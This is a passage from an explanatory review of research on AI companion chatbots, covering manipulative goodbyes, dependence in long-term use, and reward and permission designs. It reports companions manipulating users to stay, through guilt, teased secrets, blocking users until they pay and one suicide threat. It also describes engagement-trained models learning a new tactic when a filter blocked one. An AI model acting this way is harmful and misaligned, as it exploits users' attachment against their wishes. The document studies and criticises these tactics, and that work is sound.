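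The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies fell into more than one category.

The replies were randomly assigned, so the experiment is good evidence that the tactics made people stay longer. The increases were modest in absolute terms. The largest, a fourteenfold rise in messages, was from about a quarter of a message to between three and four, while time spent rose from 16 seconds to just over a minute and a half. Participants were also paid to talk to a chatbot that was new to them. In a further experiment, hinting that the user would miss something worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so this tactic does not seem to need an established relationship.

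Many people who kept talking after saying goodbye were still trying to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied at least once more, and in 75% the participant repeated that they were going. In 43% they answered politely, as they might have with a person. One participant offered to talk again after eight that evening, although the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm.

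The most effective tactic was the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). Neither the hint nor suggesting that the user was leaving too soon made people significantly more inclined to quit, although people rated both replies as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Users therefore seem more likely to abandon an app over crude tactics, such as pretending to hold someone back, than over subtle ones.

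Not every reply in the audit is clearly manipulative. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of affection or habit, and replies of this kind were the most common. Without them, the rate across the five apps would still be at least 25%. On Klenk's account, hinting at a secret is manipulative if the app would do it whether or not there was anything worth telling the user. On Susser and colleagues' account, it depends on whether the user realises that the hint is there to keep her talking.

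### Companions that resist a break-up

A user may also want to end the relationship. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Ten of the relationships were continuing. Some participants had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others had used general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Thirteen also shared excerpts they had chosen from their chats.

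One woman decided to delete her companion app after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another participant told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began reassuring it. A third said her companion blocked her during arguments. Winning it back used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

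In the most extreme case, a possessive companion on Character.AI told a woman who wanted to leave it that it would kill itself if she did. Another user had created the companion and based it on someone in a book who had a mental illness.

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface features that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Participants did not object to all of these patterns. Several valued a companion that always took their side, and one chose an app because it could create explicit images. Some users may welcome a feature that others find intrusive, which is one reason the researchers recommend that companions match the level of intimacy the user shows.

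The study shows in detail what can happen but cannot show how often. The sample was small, the researchers recruited online and directly approached some people who had posted about their relationships, and participants may have shared their most memorable conversations.

### What produced the behaviour?

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews and excerpts show companions holding onto users, but not how the companions were designed. De Freitas and colleagues list the origin of the behaviour as an open question. Apart from the operator's instructions, there are at least three possible causes. The model may have imitated human writing. Carroll and colleagues call this the simplest route to manipulation, because novels contain examples that can be too subtle to filter out. The developer may have rewarded replies that kept people talking.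 Or a user may have written a jealous or desperate character, which the model then played faithfully.

Differences between the apps do not settle the matter. Flourish is a public benefit corporation with a wellbeing product, and De Freitas and colleagues take the fact that it used none of these tactics as a sign that an app's purpose matters. But Flourish also offers a single companion, whereas the researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, some of which may have been dramatic by design. Chai is hard to explain with any simple theory, because it had published its method for selecting engaging replies two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. Chai may have changed its method, or the method may have favoured other ways of keeping people talking.

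To find the cause, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, for example by running the same model and character with and without the operator's instructions, or before and after training on engagement. Williams and colleagues could do this because they controlled the training, which outsiders usually cannot do with a commercial app.

The cause matters more for deciding how to stop a manipulative goodbye than for deciding whether a goodbye is manipulative. If the cause is an instruction, the operator can delete it in minutes. If the cause is the reward, rewriting the instructions may only hide the problem, and the booking experiment suggests that blocking one tactic can lead the model to learn another. If a user wrote the character, the operator has to decide whether a companion should stay in character when someone is seriously trying to leave.

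## Dependence and wellbeing in long-term use

A companion chatbot does little harm by keeping someone talking for an extra minute after she says good night, if nothing else changes. The bigger worry is that months of use might lead to dependence, where she finds it hard to cut down and other parts of her life suffer. Heavy use, attachment and enjoyment can each occur without dependence, though they are easily mistaken for it.

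Dependence is different from heavy use, attachment and enjoyment. A housebound man may talk to a companion for three hours a day and still stop easily when his daughter visits. Attachment is an emotional bond, and people form such bonds with friends, pets and places without coming to harm. Enjoyment of the conversation can fade while dependence remains. A woman might spend forty minutes a night with a companion she no longer much likes, lose sleep she needs, and fail each time she tries to stop.

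Psychologists describe her situation as a split between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the urge to have it again. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) explains that the two normally rise and fall together, but one can change without the other. In severe cases, such as gambling addiction, people pursue something that is ruining them. In milder and more common cases, the activity takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

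Kirk and colleagues also surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. General assistants such as ChatGPT were used for this much more often than products designed for companionship (68% against 5%). Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy*, a collection of research on AI companions, on 24 November 2026. The same day, it reported that eight in ten UK children and two thirds of adults use AI chatbots. Only some of them use chatbots for company.

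### How a companion could create dependence

Constant availability is the most obvious route to dependence. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises attachment theory as saying that people become attached to partners they perceive as safe and reliable. A chatbot answers at any hour for little or no money, and users need not worry about annoying it. Someone who feels low at three in the morning can get comfort from it within seconds. If she turns to it most nights, opening the app may become automatic when she feels low, and she may lose the habit of calling a friend.

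Other features of a companion could strengthen the habit of using it. Warmth makes each conversation pleasant. Constant agreement could make human friends, who argue and get tired, seem like hard work. Memory makes the companion more personal and harder to replace, since a new one would know nothing about the user.

A relationship with an AI companion can also continue indefinitely, whereas friends move away and courses of therapy finish. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. The user knew it was a program but still felt responsible for it.

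Knox and colleagues organise such explanations into a causal map with three columns. The first lists eight possible causes, including commercial incentives, training data and optimisation for engagement. The second lists the companion traits they lead to, such as the lack of a natural ending or "attachment anxiety", which can show up as jealousy or a fear of abandonment. The third lists the resulting harms, such as reduced autonomy and poorer relationships with other people. An effect counts as a harm only if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one.

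Knox and colleagues present every link in the map as a hypothesis for others to test. The features described above can be treated in the same way:

| Proposed link | Status |
|---|---|
| Training for engagement → clingy or provocative behaviour | Hypothesis with some experimental support, from Pang and colleagues' work on selecting replies |
| Warmth → attachment | Supported by a randomised trial (Kirk and colleagues) |
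| Memory → attachment | Hypothesis; the same trial found little effect |
| Constant availability → habitual use | Hypothesis |
| Agreement → less patience with other people | Hypothesis |
| No natural ending → continued use out of guilt | Hypothesis; some users describe this |
| Attachment → less time with people and lower wellbeing | Hypothesis; surveys fit it but cannot establish the direction |

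### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use on separate scales.

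Participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that all these effects were small, with standardised coefficients between −0.06 and 0.06. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a very strong one.

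The link between time spent and loneliness is weak evidence of harm because the researchers did not assign how long people talked. A bad month could have led someone both to use ChatGPT more and to become lonelier. Average use was about five minutes a day, which is probably too little to displace much else. The chatbot may not have caused the improvement in loneliness either, since every group used one and people might have felt less lonely by the end anyway.

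OpenAI reports that the engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. This comparison was randomised, so it is firmer evidence, but it tested a manner of speaking, not a model trained to increase use.

### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues changed the model's behaviour more precisely by using a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength of the push. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal. At λ = +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if it were personally invested in the user.

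The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether each person discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

The table compares relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). Most measures use a 0 to 100 scale, but the health measures are in standard deviations (SD).

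| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
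| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

Liking and wanting changed differently over the month. People came to like the warmer models less and the colder ones more, yet they felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer models. They also felt less understood over time. Four weeks of warmth had no detectable effect on average health, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a small average effect, good or bad.

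Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like λ = 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. People noticed it, but it didn't change how engaging they found the model, perhaps because warm models seemed personal even without it. Four weeks of short conversations may also have been too little for memories to become valuable.

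The researchers then looked at each participant's own trend. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. Warm models produced this pattern in one more person out of every 23 than cold models did, a difference of about 4 percentage points. People who discussed emotional matters with a warm model were also compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one, and the difference was one more person out of every 11.

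These figures do not mean that 23% of users became dependent. The researchers' four profiles covered everyone, so mild changes could have placed a person in this one. The profile also depends on sadness when a conversation ends. It does not record whether people tried and failed to cut down, or whether other parts of their lives suffered.

Talking about emotions every day did not improve people's emotional health, which ended up 0.06 SD worse than that of people who had discussed policy. To check whether the emotional conversations had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the model only once. The policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed much the same. This suggests a missed benefit more than harm, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

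### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had gone by the third.

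Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had continued using Replika, compared with 40 of 65 players (62%) who had continued with the games. By this measure, the games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, the researchers had assigned people to Replika and paid them to use it. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely may respond differently, and a trial of this size could easily miss a harm that affects one user in fifty.

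Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger, mostly positive effects on their relationships. This was a correlation, and their scores on a separate measure of social health did not change to match. There was also no sign that more vulnerable participants reported larger effects.

In an earlier five-week trial by Chandra and others, 149 people either talked to a chatbot about personal matters every day or used AI as they normally would. The daily users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they said they increasingly liked spending time with other people. This suggests that, at least over five weeks, people can become more attached to a chatbot without losing interest in other people.

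### Do companions make people less lonely?

Trial results vary depending on when researchers take measurements. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot than before it. They were also less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. "Feeling heard" seemed to explain the relief.

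In a longer trial, Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. After two weeks, loneliness had fallen by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

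Sam did put students in a better mood than journaling, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Li suggests this was not enough because people may need to give support as well as receive it, and a chatbot does not need theirs. That would fit the finding that students were more likely to return a person's kindness than Sam's, but the trial did not test this explanation directly.

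The comparison also put the chatbot at a slight disadvantage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the human pairs had briefly met face to face, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The same review describes a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion app improved college students' wellbeing relative to a group without it. Any daily activity designed to help could have produced some of that benefit.

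These results may well all be correct. A chat can lift someone's mood for the evening without giving her anyone to sit with at lunch. Li and colleagues do not claim that the chatbot made anyone lonelier, and students surrounded by potential friends are not the people with the most to gain from a chatbot.

### Following users for a year

Surveys can follow people for longer and include those who chose a companion for themselves. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to continue, to use it for companionship and to tell it personal things.

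Sustained use went with lower wellbeing, mainly because people who used companions more spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues calculate the size of this indirect link by multiplying two associations:

(more intensive use → less time with people) × (time with people → wellbeing) = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would therefore score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing through this route. That is a very small difference, but it is an average, and a few people could have suffered a lot.

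The researchers assumed the direction of each effect in their calculation. The study took account of wellbeing at the start, but it measured later chatbot use, time with people and later wellbeing in the same survey. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have turned to Character.AI because she was seeing fewer people. The researchers also lost touch with nearly two thirds of the original group, who may have fared better or worse than those who stayed.

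*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When people began using chatbots socially more than before, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated later, as measured by a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict feeling less connected later. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that the effects were small and cautioned against calling them a "spiral", because something else in a person's life might be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

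### Signs of addiction in users' own words

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 interactions between people and AI companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian. They looked for six signs based on a standard account of behavioural addiction: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, escalating use, distress when access is reduced, damage to the rest of life, and failed attempts to quit.

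Companions in romantic roles were often associated with changing one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to life was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), although those roles sound more practical and their users also described personal growth. This may be because people act on a coach's advice, so bad advice affects more of their lives. People might also seek a coach because they are already having difficulties in their lives.

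Individually, the signs are less alarming than the word "addiction" suggests. One is using a companion to cheer oneself up, which is why many people want a companion. Agarwal and colleagues also relabelled escalating use as attachment, which blurs an important distinction between the two. Failed attempts to quit and damage to the rest of life are much closer to dependence. The researchers inferred all of this from what people chose to post, so the figures cannot show how common dependence is among users in general.

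Expert reviews are similarly mixed. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, said that AI companions may bring risks and benefits. It described the risks as underexplored and likely to vary with the user, the purpose and the design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on both sides, including evidence that companions reduce loneliness and an account of mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika.

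### Does engagement optimisation cause dependence?

Engagement optimisation would cause the dependence critics fear only if it led agents to behave in ways that encourage attachment, and people became more attached as a result. That attachment would then have to develop into use that harms them in some way and that they cannot easily reduce.

There is reasonable evidence that optimisation changes how agents behave, but the change depends on what is rewarded. Rewarding any user reply made BlenderBot more provocative, while rewarding heart emojis made Meta's assistant say goodbye too often. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found they were becoming more relationship-seeking, by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. They suspect that developers caused this by training models on people's preferences in short conversations, when warmth is most appealing.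 Such training is not quite the same as training for engagement, and some developers may simply have wanted a friendlier product.

The link from warmth to attachment is the best supported, because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the level of warmth. They also found that the most effusive model put people off, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because an operator who optimised for engagement would tend to settle near the level of warmth that people found most engaging. In this trial, attachment and the wish for more AI companionship peaked at that same level.

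The evidence is thinnest on whether attachment becomes dependence. None of these trials followed people through real attempts to cut down over many months. Lonely people may use companions more, which would produce a link between use and loneliness even if companions had no effect on it. The trials that avoid this problem lasted between one and six weeks, often with five or ten minutes of use a day, and dependence may take longer to develop. They also reported averages, which may hide the effects of emotional use because it is concentrated in a small group of people, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

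The claim that optimising for engagement increases dependence is therefore plausible but unproven. The results described here do not rule out that people who become dependent would have done so with any sufficiently pleasant companion, in which case the optimisation would make little difference.

### A study that could isolate the effect

To separate the effect of optimising for engagement from the effect of having a companion, researchers would need two companions that differ only in their training reward. They could train two copies of one model, keeping the characters, memory and price the same. One copy would be trained to be helpful and pleasant, and the other on the same reward plus a term for replies or return visits. They would then randomly assign new users to one of the two, including enough lonely people to analyse separately, and follow everyone for at least six months, including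 those who stopped using their companion.

The outcomes should match the definition of dependence. Researchers could ask whether people had tried to cut down and failed, keep track of their sleep and time with others, and arrange a week without the companion to see how hard they found it. A third group with no companion would show whether either version helped or harmed people overall.

The study would have to be large. Suppose that 3% of users become dependent on the ordinary version and 5% on the optimised one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

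n = 7.84 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500 people

at the end of the study, where 7.84 is a constant set by those two percentages. Guingrich and Graziano's final analysis included 78 chatbot users.

Giving people an agent that researchers suspect of causing dependence is ethically problematic. A company that already trains its agent for engagement could avoid much of this problem by giving some new users a version trained without the engagement reward. Chai's published tests show that a company can run randomised comparisons on this scale, but they measured use and retention rather than how the users fared.

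### The value of companions and the cost of losing them

A companion can be worth having even if it doesn't improve anyone's mental health. Few people would demand a trial showing that crosswords are beneficial before letting an adult do them, and the word games in the Replika trial had no measurable effect on loneliness either. If someone enjoys talking to a fictional character, knows what it is and can stop when she likes, it is hard to see what right anyone else has to object.

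Some people may also gain more than the average participant. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Knox and colleagues, whose paper is about harm, note that even simple voice assistants can help autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility.

The argument that adults should be free to choose is weaker when the user is a child, when the operator hides what it has trained the companion to do, or when the user wants to stop and can't. Even then, taking the companion away may not help. Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, whose manner many people had grown fond of. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports that users described grief in both cases.

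Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. The researchers treat emotional dependency as a risk, a condition that may lead to injury, rather than as harm that has already happened. The harms interviewees had experienced included unsolicited content and safety features that made them feel stigmatised. They had to manage these problems themselves, though only the company could change the product. They wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market. All of them came from online communities about companions and were still using the technology, so people who had quit in distress were probably under-represented.

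Grief after a change to an agent is poor evidence of dependence, since people also grieve for a dog or a neighbourhood bar because they valued it. But the grief does show that an operator can cause harm by ending a relationship as well as by prolonging one. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests the effects may depend on how the disruption happens. Knox and colleagues give a hopeful example from the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-kept ones found a partner and left, which gave the child a happier ending.

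### Should alignment cover the relationship?

Alignment usually means making an AI system do what its users or developers intend. In a separate 2025 paper, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued that this definition is too narrow when people use the same system for months, because the relationship can change what they want. They proposed "socioaffective alignment", which concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological environment that it and the user create together. It requires attention to the user's long-term wellbeing, autonomy and relationships with other people, as well as to the latest request.

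Suppose a woman starts using a companion to practise for job interviews. Six months later, she wants to talk to it every evening and has stopped going to her choir. A system that follows her current wishes will talk to her every evening. But if the companion helped create those wishes, her satisfaction is weak evidence that it has served her well. The trial gives this concern some support, since people who used warm models became more interested in AI companionship than people who used cold ones.

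It is hard to decide which of her wishes should count. She may have joined the choir only because she was lonely, and she may have good reasons to prefer her new evenings. If the operator decides that she needs the choir and makes the companion duller without telling her, the operator is manipulating her for her own good. It would be more respectful to ask her what she wants from the relationship, and to ask again every few months. But the companion may also influence her later answers, and the operator can't find out what she would have said without that influence.

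A more practical problem is that wellbeing is hard to measure. Kirk and colleagues needed about 2,000 people to estimate the average effect of warmth on health, and a developer could not detect an effect that small in a single user. The developer would probably have to train the model on some quicker sign of wellbeing, which the model could learn to produce without helping anyone. Looking for better signs would mean monitoring people's moods and friendships, which many users would reasonably refuse.

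Some restraints avoid most of these problems because operators can apply them without deciding what is good for a particular person. An operator can make a companion accept a goodbye, stop it from claiming to suffer when the user is away, and leave return visits out of the reward. These rules would not help the woman decide about her choir, but they would remove some of the pressure on her decision. They may also hurt operators' business less than operators fear, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew to like the less relationship-seeking models more over the month.

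## Building and testing agents that serve the user

The obvious alternative to rewarding return visits is to reward outcomes that users endorse, measured late enough for them to have seen the results. For example, a week after a conversation, the operator might ask the user whether she is glad she had it or regrets anything she did because of it. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was working on better ways to tell whether ChatGPT is useful in the long run, not only whether people like a reply when they read it.

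### Rewards that wait for the user's verdict

Asking users later whether they are glad they had a conversation does little good if the reward also counts messages and gives them too much weight. Suppose a hook at the end of a conversation ("before you go…") adds three messages on average, but lowers the share of users who are glad a week later from 80% to 70%. Let the reward be u for each message and w for each glad user. A plain farewell then earns a higher reward only if 0.1w > 3u, so a glad user must count for more than 30 messages. If only one user in ten answers the follow-up question, and the developer counts a missing answer as zero, that threshold rises to 300 messages.

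Delayed ratings are also slow and noisy. A talkative user may receive several hundred replies in a week, and a developer cannot tell from her one rating which of them mattered. To detect a fall in regret from 10% to 9%, with the same statistical standards as the dependence study proposed earlier, a developer needs about 13,500 answers for each version of the agent. If one user in ten answers, that requires 135,000 users per version. Missing answers also bias the results, because users who disliked the agent enough to delete the app are unlikely to fill in its survey.

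A developer can get feedback sooner by training a reward model to predict next week's rating from today's conversation. But the agent will then learn to do whatever raises the prediction, just as Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye because goodbyes earned heart reactions. Keeping at least one delayed measure out of training is safer, because the developer can still use it to detect when the reward has gone wrong.

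Waiting a week also does not undo the agent's influence. Even if a pleasant mood fades, a false belief can last, and months with a companion may change a user's idea of a good evening. One partial remedy is to ask her twice, before and after explaining what the agent was rewarded for. If many users change their answer, their approval depended partly on not knowing about the reward.

OpenAI addresses a related problem in its *Model Spec*, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help her think, but must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made. Rewarding a model for actions that users later endorse could work against this rule,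 because the model would have an incentive to override her if it predicts that she will be grateful later.

### A separate record of permission

Tang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by keeping what the agent believes apart from what it is allowed to do. Its beliefs change with everything the user does. Its permissions sit in a ledger that lists what the agent may act on, for what purpose, in what way and until when. The ledger changes only by a fixed rule, K:

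next ledger = K(current ledger, action, verified permission event)

A permission event occurs when the user gives consent, changes its scope, or withdraws it. Accepting a suggestion does not count unless the system has verified it as consent.

Suppose a user likes an agent's suggestion of dinner on Friday and confirms that it may book a table. Her reaction makes the agent more confident that she enjoys having dinners arranged, while her confirmation adds permission for one booking to the ledger, and that permission expires on Friday. Even if the agent is 95% sure a week later that she wants another table, it still needs new permission to book one, which it can ask her for.

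Tang and colleagues make permission a strict condition because an agent that treated it as one more cost could override it whenever the expected benefit looked large enough. They add a second condition for severe risks:

probability(loss > H) ≤ ε

H is the largest loss the designer will accept, and ε is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. An agent with permission to book travel might therefore have to stop before buying an expensive ticket that it cannot cancel.

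They also recommend separate permissions for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments. When an agent is unsure, it should suggest or ask instead of acting. Previews and undo logs limit the damage from its mistakes.

An auditor can check much of this mechanically by comparing the agent's actions with the ledger. But the ledger covers only actions, and most of the influence described in earlier sections happens through conversation. The furniture shop's warranty bot could flatter and mislead a customer without doing anything that requires a ledger entry. A "yes" obtained by nagging would also count as verified. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for confirmation more often has drawbacks, and people who see too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

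An operator could also let users limit what the agent contacts them about and when. For example, a user might allow messages about her job search on weekday mornings until the end of June. The agent would then not have permission to message her in July to say that it missed her.

### Contact, breaks and endings

In Tang and colleagues' model, a designer can limit contact more simply by capping the total of each unwanted effect, such as interruptions, over time. A cap of three unrequested messages a week would prevent excessive messaging, but an agent rewarded for replies would still send those three where they were most likely to get one.

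In August 2025, OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT. During a long session, a box appears with the words "Just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", so a user who wants to stop has to choose the one that praises the reminder. OpenAI's announcement included no figures on whether the reminders change users' behaviour. A timer like this can catch a single very long session, but it may miss a user who spends forty minutes every night with a companion chatbot and can't give it up.

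The end of a conversation is easier to control and check. An operator can require the agent to answer a goodbye with one farewell and no question, and anyone can test this by sending it a few hundred goodbyes. But if the agent is still rewarded for long conversations, it may learn to give users a reason to stay shortly before they say goodbye. In the booking experiment described earlier, a filter that stopped the model from lying led it to talk customers out of booking instead.

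Reminders, like sponsorship labels, also rely on the user to act on them, and the labels had little measurable effect on which books people chose. Ending the conversation cleanly by default requires no action from the user.

### Measuring intelligence, adaptivity and civility

Developers need a way to measure how considerate an agent is. Deng and colleagues combined high and low levels of three qualities, intelligence, adaptivity and civility, into eight types of agent. A "Sage" is high on all three. An "Opponent", such as a bargaining agent that uses guilt, is intelligent and adaptive but uncivil. They classed ordinary target-guided dialogue as a "Cosseter", which plans well but pushes at the wrong moments and ignores the user's boundaries. To fix this, they propose choosing targets that interest the user and judging the agent by the user's satisfaction as well as by whether it reaches the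 target.

They then scored seven systems on emotional-support conversations. Four of the results, now mainly of historical interest, show why success alone is a poor guide:

| System | Success rate | Predicted satisfaction | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no extra training | 76.9% | 4.29 | 0.011 |
| Trained on counsellors' strategies and real cases | 79.5% | 4.35 | 0.008 |
| Trained on human feedback | 85.9% | 3.92 | 0.025 |
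| Trained on feedback, allowing for disagreement between people | 87.9% | 4.09 | 0.008 |

Ordinary training on feedback made the agent more successful but less satisfying, and more than doubled its score for threatening language. Accounting for disagreement among the people giving feedback eliminated that increase and recovered some of the lost satisfaction.

The civility scores came from software that detects toxic comments, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. A companion that sweetly says it will be miserable all night would probably score well. Smoothness, one of the measures of adaptivity, is how similar in meaning the reply is to the user's last message, so a skilful sales agent could score well on that. Deng and colleagues call the framework preliminary and consider people's judgements of live conversations the most effective test of civility and adaptivity.

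The training data limits what an agent can learn about consideration. In eight of the twelve datasets examined, researchers or paid workers invented the user's need. Some target-guided conversations led towards words such as "blue" or "tired", which nobody had reason to want to reach. An agent trained only on invented needs gets little practice in recognising when a real person has no need.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

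In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote "Our goal isn't to hold your attention" and said that less time spent in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company also tracks return visits, which it treats as evidence of usefulness. It argues that its interests match the user's because people whom ChatGPT helps will keep subscribing.

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with the model's behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes its "No other objectives" section, in which the company commits itself to optimising replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That wording lets OpenAI optimise for time that it considers beneficial, which could include the two hours a night that a lonely man spends talking to the model.

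OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the agency value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in hard cases.

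In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic addresses engagement through Claude's character. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic suggests that if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

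Anthropic's standard is closer to the idea of a user-endorsed outcome, and it covers dependence more directly than OpenAI's phrase about time. OpenAI is more specific about its own conduct, stating that it will not train replies to increase revenue or time spent. A company could train a model with an admirable character and still choose between versions of it by counting return visits, which a description of the character would not reveal.

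Operators' instructions can complicate the aim of serving the user. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, gave the example of a shop that tells its agent not to mention competitors and to steer customers towards the shop's own products. The approved reply follows those instructions. OpenAI reasoned that developers who restrict their users too much would lose out to competitors. This may be true of a shop whose customers can easily compare prices, but it is less convincing for a companion agent that the user feels guilty about leaving.

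Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others:

| Promise or practice | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The model avoids flattery | The replies, by running many test conversations |
| OpenAI never uses hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity | Biased replies, but not usually the instructions or the intention |
| OpenAI does not train replies for revenue or non-beneficial time | Very little without access to the training rewards |
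| OpenAI watches how often people return | Its public statements, but not how much return visits influence which version it releases |

OpenAI acknowledges that some of its commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour, and that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. Memory, notifications and other features can therefore change a user's experience without changing the model. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) also notes OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully follow the October text.

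### Testing single replies

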